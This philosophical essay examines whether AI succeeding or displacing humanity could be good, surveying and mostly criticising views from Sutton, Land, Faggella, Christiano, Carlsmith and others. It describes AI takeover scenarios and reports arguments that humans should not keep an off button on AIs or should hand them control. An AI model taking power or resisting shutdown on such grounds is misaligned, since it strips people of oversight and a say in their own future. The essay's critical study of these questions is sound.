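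1. No government or organisation can decide for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will pass to AI, or to people whom AI has enhanced. That may well happen, but he hasn't shown that it must, because steps 1 and 4 are open to doubt. In 1987, governments that disagreed about a great deal still agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. AI is far more profitable than those chemicals, so a similar agreement would be harder to reach, but step 1 doesn't rule it out. Step 4 assumes that outperforming others means outcompeting them. The cleverest people in a country seldom run it, although a machine's lead over other people could be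 much larger than theirs.

Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, though he has been more enthusiastic elsewhere. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he expects superintelligent agents to be an "unalloyed good" for the world. In *The future of AI*, a talk from February 2026, he suggested that if AI is the inevitable next step in the universe's development, we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But inevitability is a poor reason for pride, since death is also inevitable and doctors still try to postpone it.

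Sutton also described to Patel four great stages of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars formed planets, planets gave rise to life, and living things are now designing intelligent machines. The order of these stages doesn't show that each is better than the last. Astronomers expect the stars to burn out eventually, for example, and hardly anyone thinks that will be an improvement just because it comes later.

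His argument about how we treat AIs is stronger. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which quotes at length from a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, reports that he compared AIs to children and asked whether parents would want a button that turned a child off. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he thinks it would be unethical to keep powerful AIs as slaves. This is a serious objection to owning a conscious AI, though not to owning software that feels nothing. But we could free a conscious AI without giving it control of everything we have.

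Patel replied that parents try to give their children good values, and that he would worry about handing power to a generation of Nazis even though they were human. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values we can all agree on. Perhaps there aren't, but parents teach honesty without settling that question. Sutton also warned against feeling entitled to the future because we were here first, and pointed out that most people have never had much influence over it. Faggella's interview with him, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, takes its title from a similar thought. But people can still influence the future's direction without controlling it.

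The Journal's writer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. He answered that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA", and that it would be OK if people were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be. The essay's charge that people with such views believe might makes right seems unfair to this answer, because being the best possible universe is a different standard from having the strongest inhabitants. But Sutton doesn't say much about what would make a universe good, beyond having interesting things in it. The unconscious winner's factories might interest a visitor, but no one would be there to experience them.

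Google's co-founder Larry Page came closer to treating winning as proof that the winner is good. The essay summarises his view as wanting to remove the restraints on digital minds and "let the best minds win". If "best" only means "able to win", this view gives us no reason to want those minds to win.

The British philosopher Nick Land accepts the loss of humanity without promising that anybody will be happier for it. In his 1994 essay *Meltdown*, he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". He later argued that competition will select for minds that use their intelligence to become more intelligent, because they will outcompete minds with any other goal. Such minds would closely resemble Carlsmith's locusts, the imagined agents that want growth for its own sake. Carlsmith takes the prediction seriously and is frightened by it, so the prediction alone can't be a reason to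 welcome the result. Land also needs the premise that growing intelligence is worth having whatever else is lost. If the winner is unconscious, that premise implies that a universe could be a triumph even if nobody in it ever enjoyed or noticed anything. But most people who value intelligence do so largely for what it allows someone to discover, enjoy or prevent.

In a 2024 lecture, Carlsmith gave a reason to doubt the hope that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is good and pursue it. We expect alien civilisations to agree with us about mathematics because they would be studying the same structure, but the result of reflecting on values may depend on the values a mind starts with. A person who begins by caring about people, and reflects for a long time, will probably end up with a more careful concern for people. A mind that begins by caring about paper clips might spend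 the same time deciding whether an oddly bent piece of wire counts as one. Philosophers who believe that any clear thinker would discover and follow moral truths can reject this comparison, but they would still need to explain why the winning machine must think clearly about morality.

### What a successor would have to be like

Dan Faggella, the founder of Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, wants people to build a "worthy successor", which TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* describes as part of his vision of AGI. The successor would be so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future. His two main requirements are consciousness and what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that he doesn't think humans are the "eternal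 locus" of moral value.

The unconscious winner fails Faggella's first requirement, however much it owns. The flourishing winner might meet both. But the requirements don't cover how the successor should treat the people it succeeds, and a conscious, endlessly inventive mind could still be cruel. There is also no agreed test for consciousness, and a machine trained on human writing can describe grief convincingly whether or not it has felt any.

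In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander says he would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were clearly separate individuals and not a hive mind. He also hopes they would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He expects some of these to appear whatever a mind wants, since even a machine that only made paper clips would study physics to make them more efficiently, though it would have no such reason to write music.

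In 2018 Christiano proposed a way of deciding whether an unaligned AI would be a good successor. He would call it one if he preferred giving it control of the world to accepting a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If we count the aligned future as 1 and extinction as 0, the gamble is worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

By Christiano's standard, a good successor has to be worth at least 90% as much as an AI that does what people want. He roughly guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to align them, though he thought further reflection could lower this to zero or raise it above 90%. If the guess is right, a typical unaligned AI falls far short of his standard.

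An unconscious successor could be worse than no successor at all. One reader pointed out that if valuable alien life could otherwise spread through the same region of space, an expanding AI of no moral value would be much worse than our blowing ourselves up.

Christiano thought that sympathy for AI often comes from comparing it to our children. He wrote that it would be just as accurate to compare it to the companies we create, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. He also separated two properties that people easily confuse: whether an AI deserves our concern because it can suffer, and whether it wants things that we should be glad for it to get. A conscious tyrant has only the first property, so we could have a duty not to torture it and still have good reason to keep it from controlling an army.

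Christiano's example of an unaligned AI that might be a good successor depends on the AI's history. Engineers would simulate a planet like Earth until evolution produced a civilisation. They would test whether its members were kind, especially whether they would offer another civilisation the same chance, before handing them the real world. Christiano admits that this is a hopeless way to build an AI and that parts of the argument are "completely insane", but the example is useful because it isolates what matters to him. He was drawn to the golden rule, and thought that a mind whose values had formed much as ours did, and who would have helped us if our positions were reversed, might deserve the universe even if it wanted different things. The flourishing winner could qualify if its love of asteroid patterns grew out of a history like that, but its case would be weaker if that love was left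 over from a sales target.

Even so, Christiano preferred to build an aligned AI first. People who keep control can still hand it over after a century of thought, but they may never get it back if they hand it over too early.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) is more eager, arguing in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs could eventually be more virtuous than people and decide better and faster, so they should make most high-stakes decisions. Before that, there should be strong evidence that they have no hidden motives. They should be good at moral philosophy, and willing to change their values for good reasons but otherwise stable. They should also have done well at smaller tasks, such as running a company, before being trusted with larger ones.

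None of these writers counts winning as a qualification for being a good successor. Bentham's Bulldog even worries about a future in which amoral, profit-maximising AIs take over most of the world's resources, which is roughly what the unconscious winner does. People would also have to check that a successor meets the writers' conditions while they could still reject it, and an AI that gains power by underbidding its rivals never has to pass such a check.

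### What hard competition would preserve

If nobody checks the winner, anything good about it will have to survive the competition. Carlsmith compares the danger to a demanding employer who cuts holidays to the minimum that keeps people working. Consciousness, joy and beauty might be like those holidays, and competition could gradually remove them if a machine without them worked slightly faster.

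Whether a winning successor would have the qualities we value depends on how closely those qualities are tied to what helps a mind win. Carlsmith thinks there is a fair chance it would be conscious, because consciousness might come with any mind that models itself and the world well enough, and even a locust would need such models to build spaceships and fight intelligent enemies. If Pinker is right that a machine could be equally capable without being conscious, this reason for hope fails.

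Knowledge should do well, since the competitors would have to keep learning. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure, although agents might feel some when they get what they want. He answers some people's view that whatever works well is beautiful, as a gazelle is, by pointing out that missiles aren't especially beautiful. Cooperation might survive because it is useful, but perhaps only among the strong. The competition might also produce plenty of variety, with many changing strategies in something like an ecosystem rather than endless copies of one machine.

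Usefulness isn't entirely reassuring, because pain is useful too. It helps animals learn to avoid injury, and an efficient machine might have something similar for the same reason. Chickens show that success can be bad even for the winners. More than 20 billion are alive at any time, by far the most of any bird. Competition between producers has favoured birds that put on weight quickly, and at eight weeks a modern meat chicken can weigh more than four times as much as one from the 1950s. Their breed has won almost every contest for farm space, and they are presumably still conscious, but many have trouble walking.

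A few people have believed that power and goodness ultimately coincide. Carlsmith mentions the Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who thought evolution was leading towards union with God and so doubted that an asteroid could stop it. Carlsmith doesn't share this confidence, and suggests that unlimited competition might produce a world like nature today, which some people find wonderful and others appalling. He thinks a very bad result is likely enough that we shouldn't simply let the competition run.

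### More welfare from the same resources

If the winner flourishes, that is a stronger reason to think it a good successor than its victory is. It might get more happiness than we do out of the same land and energy. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such minds super-beneficiaries in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). A digital mind might cost very little to run, have many more experiences in a day than we do, copy itself quickly and feel pleasures more intense than any human can.

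Suppose that a good year of human life costs $10,000 and an equally good year for a digital mind costs $100. The same money then buys 100 times as many good years if it is spent on digital minds. Someone who thinks we should maximise total welfare would seem to have to let the machines have everything. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this difficulty in 1974 with his "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from whatever it consumes that everyone else would have to sacrifice themselves to feed it.

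Larger numbers don't always make a world better, even on views that add up welfare. Bentham's Bulldog contrasts totalism, which counts all welfare, with critical-level theories, on which a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold. Here is how two worlds compare if the threshold is 5:

| World | Total welfare | Total after subtracting 5 per life |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people at a welfare level of 50 | 500 billion | 450 billion |
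| 1 trillion digital minds at a welfare level of 1 | 1,000 billion | −4,000 billion |

The machine world is twice as good as the human one on the first view and a catastrophe on the second. Minds at a level of 50 would be better on both, but minds competing hard for resources might have little to spare for enjoyment. On a third view, which philosophers call person-affecting, an outcome is better only if it is better for someone who would exist either way. Creating a trillion happy minds would do nothing to make up for killing people, because those minds would have missed nothing if we had never created them.

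Even a committed totalist would have little reason to get rid of us. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 0.01% to humans and the rest to super-beneficiaries. The last option achieves 99.99% of what a totalist could hope for. If digital minds also made the economy 10,000 times larger, humans could live as well on their 0.01% as they do today. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a similar division, in which human values govern the nearby region of space and the AIs pursue the greatest value farther away.

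Enforcing the bargain would require someone strong enough to stop the machines from taking the last 0.01%. A simpler objection to displacing anyone for the sake of efficiency is that getting more use out of something doesn't entitle you to take it. A family of six might get far more use out of a widow's house than she does, but they may not move in without her consent. They could make her an offer, or a government could tax large houses. The benefit to the family may also be a good reason to build more houses like hers.

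In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel considers whether some future beings might matter more than we do, perhaps because they have capacities we can no more imagine than a sea turtle can understand cryptocurrency. If such beings existed, their interests might outweigh ours in some conflicts, but ours could still count. Most of us think a person matters more than a turtle, yet many countries protect the beaches where turtles nest.

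### The people who are already here

Opponents of succession can accept that a successor could be impressive. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should preserve humanity. They would consider a successor that could carry on that value only if something like climate change or an incurable virus had brought humanity close to extinction.

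*Why I am not a successionist* accepts that a successor might do better on some objective scale but still prefers our actual descendants. It imagines chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. This differs from our own descent from apes because the llamas aren't the chimpanzees' descendants, and the chimpanzees' line ends. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that the former congressman Brad Carson said at Faggella's symposium on worthy successors that he wanted AI to be a tool that lets humans flourish.

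Critics call such preferences a bias in favour of our own species, comparable to racism. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett calls it "largely arbitrary and baseless" to privilege human values over AI values from an impartial moral perspective. He expects unaligned AIs to be conscious and to share many human concepts. He would give them legal rights and some control of the future, as we do with children who grow up to disagree with us. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, he adds that running on silicon instead of carbon is no reason to treat a mind worse.

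The charge of prejudice is fair against someone who would let a conscious machine suffer merely because it was a machine. It is much weaker against someone who objects to killing people because they have lives they want to continue, since she can object to killing conscious machines for the same reason. Preferring people to the unconscious winner isn't prejudice either, because that winner has no experiences to overlook. Barnett's comparison with children supports giving AIs a share of the future, but it doesn't support letting them eliminate us, since children aren't normally allowed to eliminate their parents.

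Another reply is to accept that the preference is partial. In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who decide that the world would be better without us. He thought it fair to ask anyone who sided with them, "Which side are you on?" Parents favour their own children without claiming that they are worth more than other children. But racists ask the same question, so loyalty to a group can't justify everything done in its name. It may give us a right to defend ourselves, but it doesn't show that our winning would be better from an impartial point of view, just as Huxley's gardener could keep out the weeds without proving that pansies have more value.

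Whether people consent to a successor may matter more than what species it is. Even Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". People usually don't choose to be outcompeted. We accept this in business, where a café can take its rival's customers without asking, but the losing owner keeps her vote, her savings and her life. If losing meant giving up all of these, far more people would expect to be asked.

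Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand power to representatives, that a future without a handover might disenfranchise far more digital minds than there are people, and that on some views good decisions matter more than who makes them. The comparison with voting overlooks that voters can dismiss a government that disappoints them, while people who had handed everything to a much more capable civilisation probably couldn't take power back. The argument about digital minds is better, since a world that kept billions of conscious beings without rights would be unjust. However, giving each of them a vote would put people in a permanent minority, so it would matter a great deal who decided how many to create.

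Replacement could also happen without force. People might find machine companions so satisfying that they had fewer children, and regard the machines as their heirs. If each generation were half the size of the last, then after 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, eight billion people would dwindle to about one. Nobody would have died early or lost anything against their will. Lavazza and Vilaça would still object, because something of absolute value would be gone. So would anyone who wanted human descendants to spread among the stars. But those who care only about the interests and consent of living people would have little reason to object if the heirs resembled the flourishing winner. If the heirs resembled the unconscious winner, the last person would have left everything to machines with no conscious experience.
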